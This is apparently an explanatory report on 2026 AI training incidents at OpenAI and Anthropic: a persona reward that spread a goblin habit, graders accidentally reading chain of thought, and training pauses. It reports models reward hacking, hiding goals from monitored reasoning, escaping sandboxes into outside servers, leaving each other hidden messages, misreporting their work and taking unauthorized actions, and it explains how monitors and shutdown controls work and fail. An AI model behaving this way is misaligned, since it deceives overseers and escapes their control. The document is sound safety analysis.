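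By then the increase was larger, and staff looked at where the goblins appeared. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response. OpenAI then used Codex to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward tended to favor the answers with creatures. That percentage doesn't measure how large the advantage was, but even a small advantage can make a behavior common if training repeats it often enough.

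The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers without it. OpenAI found that mentions increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though from a much lower level without it. The model uses the same weights for every personality, so an adjustment that makes goblins more likely in one can make them more likely in the others.

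The habit could also spread through reused training data. OpenAI later uses some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as example answers for training. If the reward favors mentions of goblins, more of these answers contain them, and a model trained on the answers mentions goblins even more often. When OpenAI searched the example answers for GPT-5.5, it found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin", and too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

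OpenAI's evidence shows that both routes were possible but not how much each contributed, because the company reports no experiment in which it trained the same model without the creature answers.

Researchers outside OpenAI have reproduced the first route on a small scale. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 versions of two small open models, each to have one of four habits under one of 15 system prompts. One habit was mentioning goblins, and the researchers tested whether it also appeared under prompts not used in training. It spread widely when trained under "You are a helpful assistant", but when trained under some other prompts it stayed mostly confined to the training prompt.

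Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences all its others. Before training, they measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activity compared with its default. The smaller the change, the more widely a habit learned under that prompt tended to spread, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. The training used example answers instead of a reward, so it doesn't reproduce OpenAI's procedure exactly. But it shows that a habit can spread beyond its original prompt in a single round of training, without reusing data.

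### Why the repair took longer

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

Employees noticed this as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the product. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction was never to mention goblins, pigeons and various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The public learned about the ban in April 2026, when OpenAI posted Codex's instructions online. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that it appeared in them twice.

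OpenAI had used the same kind of repair on the Sunday night before it rolled back HH. An instruction is quick to edit but doesn't change the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove the ban on goblins and bring them back. Instructions can also fail to suppress a trained behavior completely. After Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests, a system prompt with an instruction to refuse reduced its acceptance rate from 100% to 26.2%. The original model accepted none with the same prompt.

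A rollback could remove HH quickly because the fault was in one model, users noticed it at once, and OpenAI still had the previous version. Mentions of goblins increased over several releases, so OpenAI would have had to return to a model from before November 2025 to remove most of them. Even then, they would have remained in the example answers OpenAI had saved. A company can delete such answers if it has recorded which model and reward produced each one. Otherwise it has to search the data for signs of the behavior, as OpenAI did.

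A canary release could have revealed the goblins, but only if someone had counted them. Suppose one answer in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before GPT-5.1. In a canary release that produced 100,000 answers, the old model would mention goblins about 10 times and the new one 27 or 28 times. That difference is too large to be a coincidence. But users who see one "little goblin" in an answer have no reason to complain, and ordinary quality measures would not get worse.

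OpenAI says the investigation led to new tools for auditing model behavior and fixing problems at their source, but it doesn't describe them in detail. In a separate audit, OpenAI has AI models search old conversations for places where the user's mood gets worse, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec. OpenAI doesn't train its models to improve the user's mood, which avoids repeating its mistake with thumbs-up clicks. The search would probably still miss much sycophancy, because people often enjoy flattery.

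### What goblins can reveal about harmful habits

The goblin case shows that a habit can spread from a reward meant for one setting, survive several releases and enter the next model's training data, even when the company's staff have noticed it. A harmful habit could spread the same way, and it could also start with a well-meant reward, since nobody at OpenAI set out to encourage goblins.

The goblin case doesn't show that harmful habits would spread as easily. Nothing in OpenAI's training discouraged mentions of goblins at first, but answers that helped someone build a weapon would have to get past safety rewards, data filters and evaluations that can block a launch. Deception about small things meets less resistance, as calculator hacking shows. That habit appeared in GPT-5.1 and was still present in GPT-5.4, though OpenAI hasn't said that reused data caused it to persist.

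The goblins were also unusually easy to trace because a program can search for the word. No list of words would find every answer that flatters the user or misstates what the model has done. Someone has to define those habits and build a grader that recognizes them, and the grader will make mistakes. People noticed the goblins because they were funny, so this case doesn't show how many less conspicuous habits have spread the same way.

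Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they also trained models to be sycophantic or to exploit flaws in coding tests. In one comparison, they measured how much more often a habit appeared under its training prompt than under others. The gap was about 62 percentage points for goblins, 26 for sycophancy and 19 for exploiting tests. A small gap may mean that a habit spread widely or that the model learned it only weakly, so these figures don't prove that harmful habits spread more easily than the goblin habit.

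The researchers also tried to stop the spread during training by penalizing changes to how the model answers under a reference persona. In a reinforcement learning experiment, models trained without the penalty exploited the reward in 42% to 55% of cases. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the models still became more accurate at their task. A laboratory could use this method before anyone notices a particular habit, though Zhao and colleagues tried it only on models far smaller than OpenAI's.

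## Accidental grading of models' reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's goblins came from a reward that favored something nobody had meant to encourage. Anthropic and OpenAI have also accidentally let graders read the reasoning a model writes before its answer. At both companies, the mistake affected several models before anyone disclosed it.

### Why laboratories hide reasoning from the grader

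A model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, helps developers find hazardous behavior because a model often writes down what it is about to do. OpenAI gave a model coding tasks in which it had to make every test pass in a partly written program. A second model monitored the first one's reasoning, actions and output, and was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone.

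Reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. Suppose a model writes that it will delete a failing test, and then deletes it. If the grader reads the reasoning and gives the attempt a low score, training makes both the deletion and the sentence announcing it less likely. The developers want the deletions to stop, but the score would also improve if the model kept deleting tests without mentioning it. If the grader sees only the finished code, the sentence can't affect the score, so nothing directly trains the model to leave it out.

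The same principle applies to any check that developers want to rely on later. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks of its Claude Mythos Preview model, compares the company's monitoring to a test set, the data that researchers keep out of training for a fair final check. OpenAI lost such a check in 2025, when it used thumbs-up clicks both to train and to test ChatGPT.

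A chain of thought is an incomplete record even if nobody grades it. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model fully describes how it reasons, and it cites studies in which models left out unflattering information. It makes the narrower claim that Mythos Preview has to write down its reasoning to work through a problem that takes many successive steps. Monitoring the reasoning should therefore reveal something about any complicated plan.

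### Three incidents at Anthropic

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, lists three occasions on which Anthropic exposed its models' chain of thought (CoT) to its graders.

The earliest case involved Claude Opus 4. Redwood attributes it to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid training on reasoning at all, and credits Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with clarifying this. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its report on Opus 4.5 clarifying that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

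Anthropic then broke this practice by accident. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published in February, reports that a technical error let the reward signal take reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of training attempts. Most of these attempts came late in training, and all involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. In about 8% of the attempts used to train Mythos Preview, the code that calculated the reward had access to the model's chain of thought. In these attempts, the model was operating a computer through its screen, doing office work, or solving a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

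Opus 4.6 therefore had both errors, but in February Anthropic reported only the smaller one, presumably because nobody had found the other. If the larger error also affected 8% of the attempts for Opus 4.6, as Redwood assumes, it was at least 800 times as common as the one Anthropic reported.

The error lasted through the training of at least three models. Anthropic says it identified errors in its training process while developing Mythos Preview, but its public description of this one leaves out what caused it, how it was found and how it was fixed. The company removed some text from that description to protect its intellectual property. In what it labels wild speculation, Redwood guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could have exposed the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

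Showing a grader the model's reasoning doesn't always change the score. A program that checks only whether a spreadsheet has the right total will give the same score whatever the model wrote beforehand. The reasoning is more likely to affect the score when the grader is a language model. Anthropic says the affected code included such graders in some cases, so training put some pressure on what Mythos Preview wrote in its reasoning.

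### How OpenAI found its mistake

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the grading, and said it had heard that people there worked hard at this. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake, which even well-informed outsiders had been unable to detect.

OpenAI shared a draft of its account with Redwood, which then published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood explains that during part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, the language models grading each attempt were given its reasoning as well as the rest of it. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons at length. Redwood was unsure whether this was 1.5% of all the model's reinforcement learning or of one portion. The mistake also affected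 GPT-5.4 Instant.

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on reasoning, and found the problem when it ran the system on past training runs. Redwood hopes the system will prevent a recurrence, and thinks it plausible that OpenAI has now solved this particular problem.

### Why ordinary alerts would not have fired

A reliability engineer monitoring these runs would have had nothing to react to, because letting a grader see the reasoning doesn't affect uptime, and slightly different scores for some attempts wouldn't make the loss jump enough to set off an alert.

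Throughput might change very slightly, because a language model used as a grader has more text to read. If grading normally takes 10% of a run's computation, and the reasoning doubles the grader's work on 1.5% of attempts, the run would need 0.15% more computation. Nobody would investigate such a small difference, and if the mistake had been there from the start, the graph would show no change.

Underwood's quality objective wouldn't have caught the error either. Users eventually notice if a model learns to delete protected files, but a model whose reasoning has influenced its reward may do its tasks as well as before and behave well in tests. The error would make it harder for developers to find out why the model behaves as it does. If the model had stopped writing about its bad intentions, a dashboard that counted such statements would show an improvement.

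### Testing for damage at OpenAI

OpenAI therefore had to look for damage directly. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI began by comparing graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. Their scores agreed about as often as those of two graders that couldn't see the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. If seeing the reasoning had greatly changed the reward, the scores should have agreed less often.

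OpenAI also measured monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect a model's behavior from its reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the company's test data and the code for calculating the score, called g-mean2, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. In statistics, the squared g-mean is the share of bad cases a detector catches multiplied by the share of good cases it passes. A monitor that caught 90% of the bad cases and passed 80% of the good ones would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

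The score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on the score.

In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded models' reasoning to see how much of this training it takes to change what they write. The amounts it tried didn't change the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments graded the reasoning in more attempts than the accidental grading had affected in any released model. OpenAI found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor and concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect.

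### Redwood's review of the evidence

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI. It estimates that the investigation removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. Its remaining doubts are about effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's tests to detect.

Comparing graders can't reveal a small influence. If a change in the instructions alone makes two graders disagree 3% of the time, the test can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changes 1% of the scores. Even that could matter in a very large run. Redwood supposes the training might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed 1% of those scores, the mistake would have influenced training on about 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks this could exceed the total reinforcement learning in almost any published study of how grading affects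 reasoning.

The mistake could also have suppressed one rare kind of statement. Suppose a model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the attempts whose reasoning the grader saw, and lost reward only in those. That would be 15 of every million attempts overall. (Redwood's figure is ten times as high because of a multiplication error.) The model might stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The monitorability score would hardly change, because it averages over many ordinary cases.

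Redwood tentatively puts the chance that the training suppressed worrying statements of this kind at 3%. Even if it did, Redwood expects monitors would probably notice if the model tried to do something damaging. The main loss would be evidence about the model's goals, which developers could have used to correct it or its successors. OpenAI's experiments don't settle whether such statements were suppressed, since training may change a model's tone and how readily it mentions a harmful goal at different speeds. Redwood suggests repeating the experiments with properties closer to the ones it is worried about.

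Readers' trust in OpenAI also affects how convincing they find the evidence. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the case of the suppressed goals was unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons. They added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but Redwood still thinks the account wouldn't persuade someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting only favorable results.

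### What Anthropic knows about the effects

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether its error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it considers some effect plausible. In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This suggests the model wasn't relying on a code hidden in its choice of words. The test doesn't show whether training taught the model to leave things out of its reasoning.

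In an earlier and more suggestive test, Anthropic told its models to carry out a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained with both errors, mentioned it 26% of the time. The models also differed in capability and other training, so the errors may have had little or nothing to do with the difference. To find out, Anthropic would need to train a version of Opus 4.6 without the errors and give it the same test.

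Correcting the grader doesn't undo what a model has learned, and the effects can reach later models. Anthropic began Mythos Preview's training with examples of reasoning from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of the oldest models in that chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also trains on the output of earlier models, which may be one way its models' habit of mentioning goblins persisted.

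Redwood thinks this inheritance may matter more than the accidental grading. Grading only the answer can also change the reasoning, because a model may carry habits over from its answers to its reasoning. Redwood therefore warns companies and activists against focusing too much on keeping reasoning away from graders, since that alone may not keep the reasoning informative.

### The charge of inadequate processes

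Redwood Research is more worried that the mistake was repeated than about the damage to any one model. It argues that after the small error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its process so that no grader could see the reasoning again. Future models will be more dangerous, so similar mistakes could be fatal. These mistakes may also become more common as AI systems do more of the development work, because those systems tend to do well on whatever someone might check and could miss such faults.

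The same weakness could affect other safety measures. Developers might accidentally train on their tests for dangerous behavior, or leave a small part of a model's activity unmonitored. If outsiders can't be confident that training went as planned, they have less reason to believe the safety assessment that follows.

Redwood also gives reasons not to generalize too far from these errors. Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview didn't depend much on the model's reasoning being informative, so protecting that reasoning wasn't a top priority. Redwood believes Anthropic takes more care over the measures it relies on most. It also commends the company for disclosing the errors.

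Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered Redwood's post publicly, but it had already conceded part of the criticism. In its April report, it said it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant danger with a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

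The criticism that Anthropic repeated its mistake depends partly on timing. If most of Mythos Preview's training was over when Anthropic discovered the small error in Opus 4.6, a better response couldn't have protected much of that training, though it could have exposed the larger error sooner. OpenAI's mistake also affected several models, which suggests that the weakness isn't unique to Anthropic.

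### Reliability practices that would have helped

Reliability engineering is unusually well suited to this kind of fault because engineers can test for it as objectively as they tested Anthropic's faulty compiler. If a grader isn't supposed to read a model's reasoning, changing the reasoning shouldn't change the score at all. Flattery is harder to test for because there is no set standard for how much is acceptable.

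Redwood proposes taking a random sample of finished attempts, altering only the reasoning in each, and grading them again. If a score changes, the grader is probably reading the reasoning. Some graders score the same attempt slightly differently each time, so engineers would first have to measure that variation. They could run this test whenever someone adds a training task or edits a grader, and block the change if the test fails.

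They could also make the mistake harder to commit by having the shared training software remove the reasoning before passing an attempt to any grader. A group building a new task would then have to expose the reasoning deliberately. Graders would still see some text that resembles the model's reasoning, because Mythos Preview sometimes writes such text in its answer, which the grader has to read.

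An even simpler method is to read what the graders receive. Redwood believes that checking 100 random examples would probably have revealed Anthropic's larger error, if the person checking knew to look for reasoning. The chance of finding an affected attempt depends heavily on how common such attempts are.

| Share of attempts affected | Chance that 100 random attempts include one |
|---|---|
| 8%, as for Mythos Preview | 99.98% |
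| 1.5%, as for GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% |
| 0.01%, the upper limit for the small Opus 4.6 error | 1% |

Someone would have to check about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects 0.01% of them. Sampling each kind of task separately would be more efficient. The small error occurred only in requests for reports about misuse, which made up a tiny part of the training, so a few examples from that group might have been enough to find it.

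Anthropic already had an automated review that covered every training task. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 explains that the company gave Opus 4.5 the full training codebase and details of each task, and asked it to score from 0 to 100 how likely each task was to encourage the pursuit of power or influence. No task scored above 18, apart from a few on which the review failed to run. Opus 4.5 had access to the grading code, but Anthropic had asked it about a different danger. Adding a question about whether reasoning was exposed to graders might have revealed the error while Anthropic was still training Opus 4.6.

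A blameless postmortem on the small error could have prompted that question. Postmortems usually list follow-up tasks, each with an owner and a record of whether it gets done. An obvious task here would have been to search every other grader for the same fault. Anthropic may have written such a postmortem, but if it did, the search either came too late to protect the later training or missed the larger error.

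Redwood estimates that one person should have been able to notice the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours of work, and could have built a fairly reliable check for new training tasks in about two weeks. These are outsiders' guesses, and a company with many kinds of graders might need longer, but the work would still cost little compared with training a leading model.

Accidental grading is much easier to repair when engineers find it early. If an alert had fired when the first affected attempts reached the grader, engineers could have removed those tasks and continued with the other 92% of the training, much as ByteRobust evicts a faulty machine. When OpenAI scanned its old runs, it could still correct the grader easily, but the models had already learned from the scores.

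## The training pauses of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic

In February 2026, during reinforcement learning, Anthropic's Mythos Preview began leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It also kept raising its score on a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company caught the problem early enough to return to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits. It then changed the tasks that had encouraged them and resumed training.

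The rollback discarded three days of training. A 90-day run at 97% effective training time loses slightly less, about 2.7 days, to all its breakdowns. ByteRobust would not have stopped the run, because no machine had failed. Rollback is an ordinary repair in reliability engineering, but Anthropic used it here because of what a model was learning. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped far more work because of how their models behaved.

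### Anthropic's freeze in the spring

By spring, Anthropic was adding training environments faster than it could check them. An environment consists of a task, its grader, and the simulated computer the model works on. Automated reviews flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each one, and flaws appeared faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic also traced its accidental grading of models' reasoning to several misconfigurations in the same software.

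In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. In site reliability engineering, overspending an error budget triggers a similar freeze, though Anthropic doesn't mention a preset limit. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and it put them back only after fixing them. Some flawed environments still stayed in use, partly because reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

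Also in April, Anthropic's security team took charge of a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses. The effort took priority over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria, which Anthropic didn't publish, before returning to its previous work. Most had done so by early summer.

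Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the reassignment alongside the pauses that followed the summer's incidents, but the reassignment began almost four months before Anthropic disclosed them. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations, which is where its models caused trouble.

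### What Anthropic stopped after the July incidents

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real organizations' computers on three occasions. Each time, it was taking cybersecurity tests in an outside company's environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. By design, the tests ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

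Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that it needed time to introduce live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated computers meant to contain a model's actions. Anthropic hasn't said who ordered the pauses.

For the tests, engineers built a classifier to detect attempts to escape. It blocks a flagged action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Training needed a different version, because if a blocked attempt always scores badly, a model may learn to evade the classifier as well as to stay inside its sandbox. Anthropic says it modified the training version to avoid rewarding evasion. For the same reason, graders shouldn't read a model's reasoning.

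By August 31, Anthropic was running the tests again with the new protections and had resumed most of the reinforcement learning. It kept some high-risk environments closed pending a manual review and others pending an improved classifier.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

In a more serious incident at OpenAI in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*). The models were looking for the answers to the test.

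By then, OpenAI had already paused employees' access to another model, built for long tasks, because it failed in ways that the company's evaluations hadn't covered. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new evaluations and monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused several kinds of work for different lengths of time. It described these pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, and *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later.

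| What stopped | Condition for resuming | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | A decision on each workload that it was safe | Gradual |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements, with more evidence of good behavior | August 28 |
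| Work on Astra that fell short of the strictest security standard | A move to more secure systems | Still under way on August 18 |

While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behavior and test its safeguards. It prioritized safety research when it moved Astra work to the more secure systems. Some small experimental runs were still on hold after the largest one restarted.

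Only the Astra restrictions followed from a published rule. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cybersecurity capabilities, which roughly means the ability to break into many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches this level, even if the company never releases it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

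OpenAI said Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. The company restricted Astra because of what it could do. OpenAI described the two-week pause as time it needed to meet its own standards, and did not name a rule that required the pause or a person who ordered it.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that a company should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of delaying for a fixed period. The article warns that nothing guarantees this, and reports that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. By Toner's standard, the hold on the largest run was the better pause, because it ended when OpenAI judged that it had met its requirements. But OpenAI wrote those requirements, and no outsider confirmed that it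 had met them.

OpenAI's new alarm system resembles an on-call rotation. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which also look at the model's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

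Doubt is therefore a reason to stop. ByteRobust similarly evicts a whole group of machines to remove one or two bad ones, but it does so to resume training. Monitoring behavior is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, whereas ByteDance's checkpoints slow training by less than 1%.

Fortune (2026) describes the pause after 30 minutes as automatic, but OpenAI describes a pause that the teams have to carry out. This difference mattered in an incident the following month.

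### The automatic stop that failed

On September 20, a research model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and contacted a public chatbot, although the model was supposed to have no internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic stop failed to end the run. Tom's Hardware reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

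The part of the system that evaluated the model's behavior worked, but the part that should have halted the computers did not. Reliability engineers have plenty of experience with shutdown failures. A team can test a rarely used stop command by running it regularly on an unimportant job.

OpenAI responded with its widest pause. It suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools, but let work on weaker models continue. A spokesperson said training would resume "only when we are confident" that additional safeguards and alignment improvements were in place.

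OpenAI's pause ended on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* cites the company's figure of 11 days, which means the pause began on the day of the incident. OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23. In the meantime, it had used teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

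It is hard to say whether OpenAI met its condition, because the condition depended on the company's own confidence. OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. OpenAI had also promised alignment improvements, but its account of the restart deals mainly with containment.

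The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

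OpenAI later said that its research workloads now stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). With the same detection and acknowledgment times as on September 20, a stop that fast would have ended the run after about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Nearly all of those 19 minutes would have passed before the behavior was noticed.

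### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra a few days after announcing the September pause, which did not include that model. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model misreported its own work, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

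OpenAI stopped only the release of this version. It hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. The company set no condition under which it could still release this version, so no one can later check whether such a condition was met. The later models will have to pass OpenAI's tests, and the faults may return if the rewards that caused them remain.

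Sam Altman said the decision was part of the normal course of business because users wouldn't have liked the model. If so, ordinary concern for quality might also have stopped the release. Underwood's argument would apply to an assistant that gives false reports of its own work, since users would soon find it useless.

### How the companies found out

The discoveries behind these decisions came from several places.

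| Problem | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's notes to a reviewer | Anthropic noticed them during training |
| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| Claude's access to real systems in three incidents | Anthropic searched old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Mythos 5's actions in a British test | The AI Security Institute reported them |
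| OpenAI's research model on the internet | OpenAI's behavior monitoring raised an alert |
| Deception by GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI tested the model before release |

As far as the companies have disclosed, no alert about broken machines or slow training led to any of these discoveries. Outsiders either revealed the summer's two most serious problems or prompted their discovery. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 old test runs in which Claude had internet access and found its three incidents.

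Both companies had monitored training more closely than testing. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on its largest reinforcement learning runs and on models that its employees were using, and it didn't monitor every run in which a model had tools. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterward. Tests can be risky, though they can look safer than training because the model's weights don't change. In a cybersecurity test, engineers may remove the model's safeguards, ask it to break into something, and repeat this thousands of times.

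By September, OpenAI's own monitor had detected a problem within minutes, a large improvement. One success doesn't show how often the monitor misses something, and OpenAI was still finding old incidents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. It took 84 days to notify one of them, an Australian government agency.

### The incident reports as postmortems

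Google's postmortems give a timeline, identify causes in systems, and assign follow-up work. The account of September 20 gives a good timeline. Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» توقف تدريب أقوى نماذجها بعد اختراقه لحدوده* summarizes OpenAI's report, which attributes the internet access to inadequate network filtering. OpenAI has since added two independent controls, either of which would have prevented the access, and is replacing parts of the training environment with versions that work offline. Neither Al Bayan nor Tom's Hardware reports why the automatic stop failed, which is the fault a reliability engineer would most want explained.

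The causes of the Hugging Face incident go back to earlier training. OpenAI's technical report found that this training had accidentally taught the models to cheat and to communicate with each other, and that they had been leaving each other messages since May. The messages were visible in the records for about two months, but nobody stopped them. METR published its own brief investigation of the agents in August.

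Anthropic's explanation has changed somewhat. Tom's Hardware reports that the company considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because testers had told the models they had no internet access. In its August 31 post, Anthropic blames weak operational security and two faults in the models. Some appear to have explained away evidence that the systems they encountered were real, and they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Anthropic calls these conclusions preliminary. It was planning an independent review by METR.

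Anthropic also tested its suspicion that training environments in which a model can cheat had taught its models to be reckless. Researchers trained a model on 80 such environments from the company's real training, then put it through simulations partly based on the summer's incidents. Another model made up the result of each action. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack outside systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models behaved better.

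This experiment links routine checks on training environments to dangerous behavior, because a broken grader may teach a model more than how to cheat on one task. But the experiment used only flawed environments, while Anthropic had flagged a little over 10% of the environments in its production mix. The experiment therefore shows that cheating in training can produce this behavior, but not that it did so in July. Anthropic says cheating isn't the only cause.

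All these reports list what the companies have changed. Anthropic and OpenAI don't say who is responsible for unfinished work or when it is due, so an outsider can't tell when a promised repair is late. Google's internal postmortems usually record both the person responsible and the deadline.

### Requiring a safety argument before a run continues

In every pause so far, someone had to find a reason to stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, instead proposes requiring a company to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it, ideally in the form of a safety case.

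A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to industries where failures can kill, and OpenAI gives aviation and nuclear power as examples. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

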